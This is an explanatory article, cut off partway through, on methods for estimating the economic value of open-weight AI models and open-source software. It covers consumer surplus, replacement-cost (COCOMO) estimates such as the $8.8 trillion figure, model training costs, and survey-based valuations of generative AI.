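# The economic value of open-weight AI models: methods, estimates and their use in policy

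## Open-weight models and what "economic value" means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models and those of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Only the developer and its licensed partners can run a closed model, and others pay to use it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on closed models. Economists, companies and campaigners have put dollar figures on the value of open-weight releases, partly because officials are debating whether to restrict them. The figures quoted in that debate range from hundreds of millions of dollars to trillions, and much of the spread arises because people use "value" to mean different things.

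### What a developer releases

A language model is a neural network, a program that turns text into more text by passing it through very large tables of numbers called weights. The weights start out close to random. During training, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts every weight so that the network predicts the text better. The textbook publisher McGraw Hill, in *Why AI's Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI*, compares the weights to millions or billions of adjustable dials. Once training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone who has that file and a program to apply it can run the model without asking its developer.

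The file costs almost nothing to copy, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of making a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Using the model also costs money, since every answer takes computing time on specialised chips. Open-source software, such as a free spreadsheet program, costs its user next to nothing to run, so a figure borrowed from software does not carry over neatly to models.

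Open-weight AI differs from open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a separate definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose, and to study, modify and share it, without asking permission. To make this possible, the developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". Developers of open-weight models typically publish the parameters but keep the training code and data private.

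Volunteers tested existing models against the definition, and the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports the results. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed under different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had legal terms incompatible with open-source principles, or both. Most of the models that the public knows as "open" are among those that failed.

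The rule on data is disputed. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition that lets developers withhold any of it makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that copyright and privacy law often let developers train on data they may not republish, such as medical records, and that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

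For estimating value, what each kind of release lets people do matters more than the dispute. With the weights alone, a firm can run the model, host it for others, and fine-tune it by training it further on its own data for a particular job. It cannot rebuild the model or trace a behaviour back to the data that caused it. *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) describes work that needs more than weights, in which researchers inserted new information into the training data of Olmo, a fully open model from the institute Ai2, and watched the model memorise or forget it. Some of the research value credited to "openness" therefore comes only with the fuller kind of release. The article also cites an $8.8 trillion estimate, but this is for the value of open-source software, not of AI models.

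Economists rarely make this distinction. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, call the whole Llama family "open-source", including the version that failed the test above. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, acknowledge the debate and deliberately use the broad sense, arguing that weights alone let people use a model for free and put pressure on prices.

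### Who sells inference

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Sellers usually price it per million tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. In November 2025, for instance, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5.

Several kinds of firm take part in this market. Developers train the models, and those that keep their models closed sell access directly and often through a licensed cloud company as well. Independent hosts such as Together AI, Groq and Cerebras run computing clusters and sell access to open-weight models that others trained. Aggregators give a customer one connection to dozens of sellers. The largest is OpenRouter, which is the source of much of the public data on usage and prices. Some firms and individuals run the weights on their own machines, paying for hardware and electricity and keeping sensitive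 data in-house. Because they buy no tokens, their use does not appear in market data.

Open-weight models have far more sellers than closed ones. Nagle and Yue found that only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5, while 16 hosts offered DeepSeek-V3. More sellers of a closed model do not necessarily mean more competition. Five sellers offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot keep its price up this way, because any rival can download the model and offer it for less. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 inference providers at the start of 2025 and 90 near the end of the year, most of them serving open-weight models. They found that those models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with the same benchmark scores.

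Most estimates of value start from that price gap. But *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports live measurements showing that the same model can differ so much between hosts in quality, speed and availability that a buyer cannot choose on price alone. An analyst who treats the cheapest listed price as the model's price may therefore be counting savings that come with a worse service.

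### Gains, profits and transfers

Consumer surplus is the most a user would pay for something, minus what the user does pay. Producer profit is what the seller takes in, minus what it costs to serve the customer. The gain to society is the sum of both across everyone affected. A transfer moves money from one party to another without making society richer or poorer, so it drops out of the sum. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same approach in its theoretical model, where welfare is the sum of the developers' profits, the profit of the firm that deploys their models, and consumer surplus. The licence fees that pass between the firms cancel.

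Suppose a closed model costs its user $100 and costs its provider $30 to serve. The user switches to an equally good open-weight model that costs them $20 and costs its host $15 to serve.

| | With the closed model | With the open-weight model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's bill | $100 | $20 | user gains $80 |
| Closed provider's profit | $70 | $0 | provider loses $70 |
| Host's profit | $0 | $5 | host gains $5 |
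| Real cost of serving | $30 | $15 | society gains $15 |

The user is $80 better off, but society gains only $15, the amount by which the real cost of serving fell. The other $65 of the user's gain is profit that used to go to the closed provider. The provider loses $70 in total, and the remaining $5 goes to the host.

A second person would pay up to $50 for such a model and so never bought the closed one. At $20 this person buys and enjoys a surplus of $30, while the host earns another $5. Society gains $35 and nobody loses anything. This is more than twice the gain from the switcher, yet a count of money saved would leave the newcomer out, because they were not paying for a model before. Pricing the newcomer's use at the closed model's $100 would make the opposite error, showing a saving of $80 for someone who values the service at $50.

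This example assumes that the two models are equally good. If the closed model is instead worth $20 more to the user, perhaps because it fails less often, the user still gains $60 by switching. Society, however, saves $15 in serving costs and loses $20 in quality, so it is $5 worse off. A user's private saving and society's gain can therefore differ in sign as well as in size.

The example also leaves out the cost of training, as if both models already existed and had been paid for. That is reasonable for a single month but not over several years, because the provider's $70 helps to repay that cost and finance the next model.

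### What would have happened otherwise

All of these sums depend on what would have happened without the thing being valued (the counterfactual). In the example, the user's alternative was a closed model at $100. If a second open-weight model were available at $22, losing the first would cost the user $2, while losing every open-weight model would still cost $80. For a rule that blocked only some releases, the better estimate would be closer to the smaller figure, at least where the remaining models are close substitutes.

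The counterfactual also distinguishes realised value from unrealised value, which people often confuse. Realised value is what current users of open models gain compared with their next-best option. Unrealised value is what users of closed models might gain by switching to open ones. Nagle and Yue estimated both for 2025. They put realised value at no more than $1.23 billion, based on what users of open models would have paid for the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well. They put unrealised value at $24.8 billion, assuming that all usage of a closed model would switch wherever an open model was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks.

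If open-weight models vanished, their current users would lose the realised value. The unrealised value is a guess about people who could already switch but have not. Some of them may not know about the alternatives. Others may have reasons that no benchmark captures, such as the expense of rebuilding their systems around another model, or wanting a large vendor they can hold liable if something goes wrong. In the invented example, a user who values these reasons at more than $80 has no unrealised gain. Nagle and Yue caution that they observe only price and benchmark scores, and they call their result consumer savings, a term inspired by consumer surplus.

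### Why a free good barely registers in GDP

Gross domestic product is a poor measure of the value of open-weight models because it sums market transactions in final goods and services, and a download involves no payment. Statisticians can see the spending around the download, such as the host's fee, the chips and the electricity. If the switcher in the invented example is a household, recorded spending on AI falls from $100 to $20, although society is better off. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value* describes how GDP similarly fell when free messaging replaced paid texts, even though consumers had gained from WhatsApp. The article also describes an attempt to measure what GDP leaves out, in which researchers offered people money to give up Facebook, a free service, for a month. The median participant wanted $42.17.

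Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026) use a more conservative method in *The Progression of "Free" Digital Content to AI*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles American GDP. They treat free content as barter, in which households receive a service in exchange for viewing advertising or giving up personal data. They include the free versions of AI chat tools, which they assume are marketing for the paid versions. Counting all free content this way, AI and otherwise, raises American GDP growth by 0.22 percentage points a year between 2022 and 2025.

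Even with that correction, GDP would miss most of what matters here. Only household use adds to GDP directly. A free service used by a business is an input to something the business sells, so its benefit can appear only indirectly, in what the business produces. Nakamura and colleagues also value free content at what it cost to produce, as national accountants do for much else, and say that this is not consumer surplus. A free service that costs $15 to provide and is worth $50 to its user would therefore enter the accounts at $15.

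### Questions to ask of any estimate

1. Value of what? The figure may cover one model, all open-weight models, or open-source software in general. It may cover direct use alone or also research and fine-tuning. Nagle and Yue, for example, leave out fine-tuned models, chatbot subscriptions, and image and video generation.
2. To whom? A saving to users is not a gain to society, and a transfer cancels only when both parties are inside the boundary. If a European user in the invented example leaves an American provider for a European host, Europe gains $85 and the United States loses $70.
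3. Compared with what? The alternative could be a closed model at its list price, the cheapest adequate closed model, another open-weight model, or going without.
4. Over what period? Demirer and colleagues found that models at the frontier in 2023 had become roughly a thousand times cheaper by late 2025, so nobody can safely multiply one summer's saving by ten years.
5. Actual or potential? Either users already have the gain, or they would first have to change what they do.

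## Replacement cost: what it would take to rebuild open software or an open model

Replacement cost values a free product by estimating what it would cost to make again. Nakamura and colleagues do this for free digital content, and the $8.8 trillion figure for open-source software starts from the same idea. The analyst needs to know how large the product is and what people who make such things earn, but needs hardly any data on users. Replacement cost is therefore one of the easiest estimates to produce, but it can also be far from what users gain.

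### Pricing lines of code

In October 2004 Jeff Merkey offered $50,000 on a developers' mailing list for a one-time licence that would have let companies build closed products from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Ingo Molnar estimated in reply that rewriting the kernel from scratch would cost about $176 million. Wheeler (2004) describes the exchange in *The Linux Kernel* and recalculates the cost.

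Molnar's figure came from the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, a set of formulas that the software engineer Barry Boehm fitted in the late 1970s to the records of 63 projects at the aerospace company TRW. The simplest version needs only the length of the program in thousands of lines of code (KLOC):

- Effort in person-months = 2.4 × KLOC^1.05
- Schedule in months = 2.5 × Effort^0.38

A person-month is one person's work for one month. The first exponent is slightly above 1, so a program ten times as long takes more than ten times the work. The schedule is how long the project lasts with a team of suitable size. To turn effort into money, Molnar took a salary of $56,286 a year and multiplied it by 2.4 for overheads, which comes to about $11,257 a month. The same rates give these results for two invented programs:

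| | 10,000 lines | 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 26.9 person-months | 302 person-months |
| Schedule | 8.7 months | 21.9 months |
| Average team (effort ÷ schedule) | 3.1 people | 13.8 people |
| Cost | $303,000 | $3.4 million |

The kernel had 4,287,449 lines, which gave 15,632 person-months and the $176 million.

Wheeler accepted the method but used COCOMO's parameters for harder projects, because a kernel is much harder to write than a typical application. Wheeler put the kernel in a middle category, where effort is 3.0 × KLOC^1.12, and then raised the result by 55% to allow for its complexity and other features, net of a deduction for its developers' skill. The new total was 54,344 person-months, or $612 million. Wheeler's judgement of the kernel's difficulty therefore multiplied the estimated cost of the same code by 3.5.

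Wheeler also warned that cost and value are different. A program that nobody wants is worth nothing, however much its developers spent. If people would pay to redevelop a program they rely on, the redevelopment cost is a lower bound on its value. That condition is easy to accept for Linux, but an analyst who adds up millions of projects cannot check it for each one.

### What American developers put in each year

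In *Measuring the Cost of Open Source Software Innovation on GitHub*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, Santiago Calderón, Guci and colleagues (2022) applied COCOMO to 7.75 million projects on GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code. They kept projects with a recognised open-source licence, dropped any that were copies or archived, and collected every change developers made between 2009 and 2019. They used profile details such as location and email address to assign the 3.2 million contributors to countries, then valued the US contributors' time at average US wages, multiplied by 2.02 for overheads.

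The result was $36.2 billion of American investment in open-source software in 2019, about half of what the US national accounts record for software that private organisations write for their own use. Adding investment from earlier years, and writing off a third of the value each year, gave a stock of $72.3 billion.

The working paper's formula multiplies the monthly cost of a developer by the schedule, whereas COCOMO multiplies it by the effort. For the 10,000-line program in the table, this means paying for 8.7 months of work instead of 26.9. For the Linux kernel, it would mean paying for 98 months instead of 15,632.

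In *From GitHub to GDP*, the journal version of the study, Korkmaz, Santiago Calderón and colleagues changed the formula. They multiply the schedule by the size of the team, which they infer from the amount of code, taking 65,000 lines as the most that one contributor typically adds in a month. COCOMO's rate for the 10,000-line program is about 370 lines per person-month. The gap probably arises because developers upload many lines that nobody typed, and Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that data files and automatically generated documentation inflate the count. The totals barely changed, at $37.8 billion for 2019 and $74.3 billion for the stock.

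Korkmaz and colleagues tested this total by putting every project in COCOMO's hardest category, and the yearly estimates rose by less than 4%. They conclude that the results are stable, but much of that stability comes from the formula. Moving the 10,000-line program from the easiest category to the hardest raises its effort from 26.9 to 57.1 person-months but lengthens its schedule only from 8.7 to 9.1 months. A calculation based on effort would have been far more sensitive to the choice of category, as Wheeler's was.

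Other errors make the figure too low. About two-thirds of the activity came from people whose country the researchers could not identify, and the data leave out projects hosted elsewhere or with non-standard licence files, including the Python language itself. The figure is best read as a rough measure of what Americans put into open-source software in a year, whether or not anyone used the result.

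### Rebuilding once and rebuilding everywhere

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou took users into account in *The Value of Open Source Software*, a Harvard Business School working paper of January 2024. According to The Decoder's *Study*, they used a census of the open-source code in companies' products and data from the firm BuiltWith on the code that runs on companies' websites. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the BuiltWith data covers nearly nine million sites. The researchers counted the lines in each package (a reusable piece of software), used COCOMO II, a later version of the model, to convert them to labour, and priced the labour with salary data from 30 countries, according to heise online's *Harvard study*.

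"The Value of Open Source Software" (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) gives two estimates of replacement cost. Rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every firm that used a package had to rewrite it alone, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, the figure people usually quote.

Whitacre (2024) explains in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”* that Hoffmann and colleagues reached the second total, $8.8 trillion, by multiplying the cost of rebuilding each package by the number of companies they estimated to be using it. If 10,000 firms use the 10,000-line program from the table, which costs $303,000 to rebuild once, rebuilding it at every firm costs $3.03 billion. Dividing $8.8 trillion by the first total, $4.15 billion, gives a cost-weighted average of about 2,100 firms using each package.

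Without open source, firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software, according to a claim that Meta has since repeated in its case for open AI. Whitacre traces the claim to an estimate that firms spent $3.4 trillion on software in 2020. Adding $8.8 trillion to that gives $12.2 trillion, about 3.6 times the 2020 figure. Nagle summarizes this as firms spending "3.5 times more", but the extra spending is about 2.6 times the 2020 figure.

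The sum also adds a one-off cost to a yearly one. Firms spend $3.4 trillion every year, but they would pay the $8.8 trillion rebuilding cost only once. If they spread that cost over three years, roughly the code's life implied by the bureau's depreciation rate, they would spend about 1.9 times as much as now in each of those years. Including the cost of maintaining the code would raise that ratio.

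Wladawsky-Berger (2026), in *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*, reports that Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, including the $8.8 trillion figure, range from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion depending on the assumptions. By the same arithmetic, firms would spend between 1.8 and 4.9 times as much on software as they do now.

Most of the total comes from a single programming language. Heise online gives these figures for rebuilding the packages in each language once:

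| Language | Cost of rebuilding once |
|---|---|
| Go | $803 million |
| JavaScript | $758 million |
| Java | $658 million |
| C | $406 million |
| Python | $55 million |

Go and JavaScript software would cost nearly the same to rebuild once. If every firm had to rebuild the software it uses on its own, Go would account for more than $5 trillion, over four times as much as JavaScript and more than half of the total. If the language figures are parts of the same totals, Go packages have on average more than 6,000 firms using them, and everything else has about 1,100 or fewer. Gaynor, in *Putting a Price Tag on Open Source*, considers such estimates unreliable because the best paper on the subject attributes 90% of the value to software written in Go. The share implied by heise online's figures is lower, but both shares are hard to reconcile with what developers use. Whitacre notes that Go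 was not among GitHub's ten most used languages, and that Hoffmann and colleagues added it to their breakdown because its use was growing. Whitacre found no sign that this choice changed the $8.8 trillion estimate. The greater worry is that an error in counting the firms that use Go would directly change that estimate.

Hoffmann and colleagues' $4.15 billion looks odd beside the bureau's figure. The bureau put a single year of American work at $36.2 billion, nearly nine times what Hoffmann and colleagues put on rebuilding the widely used packages of the whole world. Several differences push the two apart:

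- The bureau counted every project with an open licence, and in 2019 four out of five of those took less than one full-time person's work. Hoffmann and colleagues counted only packages that many firms use, and left out operating systems.
- The bureau counted all the lines that developers added during the year, including lines that replaced older ones. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the lines in the package.
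- The bureau used American wages and doubled them for overheads. The 30 countries in the other study include some with much lower pay.

Leaving out operating systems makes a large difference. By Wheeler's method, redeveloping the Linux kernel alone would have cost about $3 billion in 2011. Villa (2024), in *Eight triiiiiilllion dollars*, argues that the $8.8 trillion estimate is therefore too low and that it also seems to omit web browsers. The Linux Foundation's *How much is open source worth* gives an older COCOMO estimate of more than $5 billion for the 115 million lines of code in the foundation's own collaborative projects.

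### Build, borrow or buy

Whitacre, who worked at the software company Sentry and has long campaigned for better funding of open source, accepts the $4.15 billion but rejects the step from it to $8.8 trillion. A firm that needs software can buy it, borrow it (as users of open source do) or build it. If borrowing became impossible, most firms would buy. His example is curl, a small program for transferring data that tens of thousands of companies use. If curl had never been free, one company would have written it and sold it to the others, instead of each company writing its own.

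In an appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues consider the case where one firm recreates each package and charges for it. Whitacre reports that the total came to $177 million, nearly 50,000 times less than their $8.8 trillion estimate. At that value, firms would spend 0.005% more on software than they do now. The paper's abstract does not mention the lower figure.

The appendix says "we place stronger emphasis on the labor cost approach", which gives the larger number, because the purchase method is complex and lacks data. Whitacre emailed the three authors that this was unconvincing, since the labor cost approach needs assumptions that are at least as strong. When Whitacre posted the email on a forum for open-source maintainers, Nagle had not answered Whitacre's earlier messages on social media. The Linux Foundation, which sponsored the study, repeated the 3.5 ratio and a rounded $9 trillion when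 it later appointed Nagle as an adviser. Nagle and Yue's estimate of realised value assumes that users would buy rather than rebuild.

Whitacre is right that firms would mostly buy, but the $177 million figure is also hard to believe. Sellers would have to spend $4.15 billion rewriting the packages, more than 20 times as much. If the $177 million is a year's sales, they would need more than 23 years to recover their costs, and nobody would enter such a business.

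Other estimates based on the price of buying software are far higher. Greenstein and Nagle valued the copies of Apache, a free program that runs websites, in use in 2013 at between $2 billion and $12 billion. Korkmaz and colleagues explain that this was based on what equivalent software would have cost. The range is sixfold because an analyst has to decide which paid product counts as equivalent. Even the lowest figure for this one program is eleven times the appendix's value for all the widely used packages together. In a follow-up, Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein found more than $4.5 billion of web server software missing from the economic measurement of American organisations between 2001 and 2018.

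Suppose one company rewrites the invented program for $303,000 and sells it to all 10,000 firms for $50 each. The firms pay $500,000, of which $303,000 covers labour that society would not otherwise have needed. The other $197,000 is profit, a transfer from the firms to the seller. The loss to society is therefore $303,000, plus the time everyone spends waiting for the new version. If every firm had rebuilt the program itself, the loss would have been $3.03 billion.

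Some firms would value the program at less than $50 and go without it, and the sum should include their loss too. Gaynor thinks such losses are large even at very low prices. If the program cost one cent, the maintainer would have to set up payments and decide what counts as a copy, and each customer would have to register a new supplier. Much of open-source software's value may therefore come from the price being exactly zero, and neither the $4.15 billion nor the $177 million figure includes that value.

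The $8.8 trillion is thus closer to an upper limit than to an estimate. Setting aside delays, a firm that could rebuild a package at the estimated cost would lose at most that cost if it lost access to the package, and less if it could buy a cheaper substitute. People who repeat the number often miss this. The Open Logistics Foundation, for example, describes it as what companies would spend if they had to "buy or develop" the software, but the calculation assumes that they cannot buy a substitute.

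### Code that AI can rewrite

All of these figures depend on how long people take to write code. Korkmaz and colleagues point out that the first version of COCOMO reflected 1980s working practices and the second reflected 1990s practices, and that AI coding tools may have made both outdated.

In February 2026 Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at the internet company Cloudflare, used Anthropic's Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites. According to gu-log's *One Person, One AI, One Week, $1,100* (2026), the new version took a week, covered 94% of the functions that Next.js offers to programmers, and cost about $1,100 in tokens. At Molnar's 2004 rates, COCOMO would estimate the same cost for about 47 lines of code. Even with a week of Faulkner's salary added, the total is far below any COCOMO estimate for rebuilding Next.js. *Clean room coding in the age of AI*,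 from the law firm Reed Smith, describes a similar fall for independent rewrites in general, from many months of work by a team to less than a week for one developer with AI agents.

COCOMO-based estimates are proportional to the cost of labour. If AI cuts the labour needed to write a given program by 90%, the same method reduces the $8.8 trillion estimate to $880 billion, even though firms run the same software and get the same use from it. The lower figure makes no sense as a measure of usefulness, but it is partly right as a measure of what firms would lose if the software disappeared, because a firm that can rebuild a program in a week loses little without it.

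Poor quality and upkeep make that loss larger than the token bill suggests. Security researchers found dozens of vulnerabilities in the Next.js rewrite within days, according to *AI Clones and the Explosion of Libre Software* (2026). A firm with its own version also has to maintain it. Wladawsky-Berger reports a Linux Foundation survey in which the average organisation kept 86 private versions of open-source components, each needing about 60 hours of work per release. AI will reduce these hours too, but some costs remain even when agents do the work. Rimet (2026) argues in *Open Source Is Rocket Fuel for AI Agents* that a good, well-documented library saves an agent tokens, and therefore money, compared with writing the same functions anew.

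A rewrite also depends on an original. Faulkner had a finished design to copy, and the code, or code much like it, was probably in the model's training data. Reed Smith raises this as an unsettled legal question, since an independent rewrite traditionally requires authors who have never seen the source. Willison (2026) describes a dispute over chardet, a library that detects text encoding. Its maintainer used AI to write a new version, released it under a different licence, and conceded that the usual separation between the old code and the new authors did not exist. The $1,100 is therefore the cost of replacing one package in a world full of open-source software. Working out what Next.js should do in the first place cost much more, and in a world that had never had open-source software, somebody would have had to pay for that work.

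### Rebuilding a model

Lines of code are almost useless for estimating the cost of a language model, because the program that trains it is short and most of the money goes on computing time, research staff and data. The nearest equivalent of a COCOMO estimate is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the hourly price. DeepSeek published such an estimate in its technical report on V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

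DeepSeek stated that its cost figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, at least 35 times as much. The figures differ partly because they describe different models and partly because they count different costs. A laboratory tries many designs and abandons most of them before the final run, and buying a cluster of chips costs far more than renting it for two months.

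The choice of which of these costs to include in a replacement estimate depends on what the rebuilder knows. Someone with the full recipe could skip most of the experiments and pay for little more than the final run, while someone who has only seen the model work would have to repeat much of the research. Other things equal, replacement cost is therefore higher for an open-weight model than for a fully open one, which comes with its recipe. An analyst who treats replacement cost as value will assign the open-weight model a higher value because its developer withheld the recipe.

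A rebuilder can also use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model supplies worked answers in bulk, so the new one can reach a given level of performance with much less data collection and experimentation. The new model usually performs somewhat worse than the one it learned from, and companies that sell closed models commonly forbid customers to use the outputs to build competitors. Where distillation is possible, replacing one model may be cheap if a comparable one remains available, but replacing every strong model at once would be expensive because there would be none left to learn from.

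Multiplying replacement cost by the number of users, as Hoffmann and colleagues did for software, gives an absurd result for models. If 10,000 firms each repeated DeepSeek's final run, they would spend about $56 billion. Almost all of them would instead buy access to a closed model or download another open one, and the market for both already exists. The rebuilding assumption is somewhat easier to defend for software, because a free package often has no existing paid substitute. SiliconANGLE's *Research shows open source fuels economic growth, AI innovation* (2025), an interview with Nagle, describes heavy spending on training as one reason open AI is harder to value than open-source software.

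Age also matters more for models than for software. The bureau wrote off a third of the value of software each year, and the thousandfold price fall that Demirer and colleagues found suggests that models lose value faster. Anyone replacing a 2023 model would look for the cheapest current way to get the same ability rather than retrain it at its 2023 cost. Once a newer open-weight model matches the old one, the cheapest way is to download the newer model for free, even if the old one cost $100 million to train.

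### Cost far above use, and far below it

In the invented example from the first section, a user paid $20 a month for an open-weight model and could have had a nearly identical one for $22. Suppose the first model cost $100 million to train. Withdrawing it would cost 100,000 users $2 a month each, or $2.4 million a year in total, and would cost 10 million users $240 million a year. The training cost is the same in both cases, so it is about forty times the users' yearly loss in the first case and less than half of it in the second.

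The same spread appears in software. Python is the second most popular language on GitHub, but by heise online's figures the widely used Python packages would cost only $55 million to rebuild. Meanwhile, the bureau's total includes the full cost of projects that only their author has ever run. Villa recalls that Jonathan Band and Jonathan Gerafi valued Wikipedia in 2013 at between $2 billion and $80 billion, depending on the method. According to Villa, they could consider what readers would pay because they had some idea of how many readers there were.

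Replacement cost limits users' losses only when they can pay to have a withdrawn model rebuilt. If 10 million users would lose $240 million a year without the model, they would do better to pay $100 million for a new one, provided they could organise themselves to do it. Their loss would then be the cost of rebuilding plus whatever they lose while they wait. Somebody must also be allowed to rebuild the model and release it. If a rule forbids the release, users lose the difference in value between the withdrawn model and the best option the rule still allows, however cheap training becomes.

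## What users say and what firms gain: surveys, productivity studies and growth estimates

Replacement cost depends on the work that went into a product. To measure how much users benefit, researchers have to survey them or observe what changes when they adopt the product. Economists have surveyed people about AI chatbots and compared firms and countries that use more or less open-source software. None of these studies covers open-weight models alone, so each figure needs some adjustment before it applies to those models.

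### Asking people what they would give up

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give to get something. Willingness to accept is the least the person would take to give it up, and it is usually higher. Economists prefer willingness to accept for valuing things people already have, so it suits assessments of a rule that would take away a model in use. Willingness to pay is arguably the better measure for a future model.

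Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, measured willingness to accept with a choice experiment:

1. They recruited American adults through the online survey panel Prolific, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, and screened out anyone who had never used generative AI.
2. They asked each person one question: would you give up all AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month, starting tomorrow, in exchange for a certain sum? The survey software picked the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.
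3. They fitted a curve to the answers. In their model, the probability that a person accepts a sum p is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln p)), and the data determine α and β.
4. They read two values off the curve. The median is the sum that half of users would accept, which is e^(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve of refusals between $0 and $500.
5. They multiplied the mean by the number of American users and by 12 months.

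Each person answers only yes or no, which is easier than naming a price. But the researchers learn very little from each answer, so they need a large sample.

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson announced the best-known result of this method in the Wall Street Journal in August 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their estimate that Americans gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. Slides by Collis give the calculation, which is 82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12. They also give the share of users who refused each sum, in a round that used slightly different sums. Joining those points with straight lines reproduces the $98:

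| Sum offered for one month | Share who kept the tools | Area since the previous sum |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.8 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.1 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.9 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $5.8 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.3 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $26.6 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $49.6 |

Half of these users would have accepted roughly $3 to give up every AI tool for a month. Half of the $98 comes from the last row, where the curve is based on only two points. The total therefore depends on a minority who turned down large sums, and a person loses nothing by turning down a hypothetical $400. If one respondent in ten had refused any offer on principle, those people alone would account for $40 of the $98. In the 2026 round, fewer than 0.3% of respondents failed a check on whether they were reading the questions, which rules out a good deal of careless clicking but not refusals on principle.

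The upper limit on the offers, by contrast, lowers the estimate. In March 2026, 12% of users refused $500, and the calculation counts them as if they would have accepted it. Extending the curve to $1,000 would add at most $60 per user per month, or $83 billion a year.

The estimate has grown quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the mean value per user at $98 a month in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026, while the median rose from $3.39 (they also give it as $2.27) to about $11.40. The number of users also grew, from 98.8 million to 115.3 million, and the yearly surplus rose from $116 billion to $172 billion. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that tracks the figure, reports $183 billion for July 2026. In Nguyen's figures, the growth since March came from new users, because the value per user fell slightly.

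The same $98 appears in the estimates for 2024 and July 2025, so Collis and Brynjolfsson seem to have applied a mid-2025 valuation to the smaller number of users in 2024. A survey of 502 people in December 2024 gave a median of $0.52, from which Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that earlier valuations were minimal. The 2024 surplus may therefore well have been smaller than $97 billion.

For the value of open-weight models, the wording of the question matters more than any of this, because people were pricing the loss of every AI tool at once. In March 2026, 81% of them used ChatGPT and 55% used Gemini, both of which run on closed models. Someone who lost only the open-weight models could still use the free version of ChatGPT. The survey results suggest that this loss might be small. People who used several tools did not value access significantly more than people who used one, and users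 of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly from each other in how much they valued it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user.

A choice experiment could measure the value of open-weight models by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up open-weight models but keep closed ones. Many respondents would be unable to answer, because an app or a company's help desk can run on an open-weight model without its users knowing.

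### Asking firms

In a survey for the Linux Foundation, which hosts and promotes open-source projects, the management scholar Henry Chesbrough asked companies about the benefits and costs of open-source software and what their next-best alternative would be. He was right to ask about the alternative, since the value of open-source software depends on what companies would do without it, but respondents are poorly placed to answer. A company has no invoice for software it got for free, and few managers have priced a replacement they never needed.

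The answers also depend on which alternative the respondent has in mind. The invented 10,000-line program costs $303,000 to write, but a seller could offer it for $50. A manager who imagines writing it in-house will report a benefit of $303,000, and one who imagines buying it will report $50. The average of the two answers describes neither case.

The choice of respondents pushes the results upwards, because companies that tried open source and abandoned it are less likely to take part, and the person who answers often runs the company's open-source work. The sponsor also has an interest in the results. In the foreword to the Linux Foundation's *2025 Open Source ROI Survey*, a later study of returns, Chris Aniszczyk of the foundation hopes that the findings will help advocates show the business value of contributing. Surveys like these are good evidence of why firms choose open source and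 which costs they notice, but weak evidence for a dollar total.

### Do firms that use open source produce more?

Economists can look at what firms produce instead of asking their managers. Frank Nagle, who co-wrote both the $8.8 trillion estimate and the estimate of realised value, did this for open-source software. His data, described in *Capturing Value From Free Digital Goods* in MIT Sloan Management Review, cover technology use at more than 1,500 American companies from 2000 to 2009.

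The main obstacle is that more productive firms may adopt first. Suppose that well-managed firms produce $120,000 per worker and the rest produce $100,000, and that only the well-managed ones install open-source software. Adopters will look 20% more productive even if the software has no effect.

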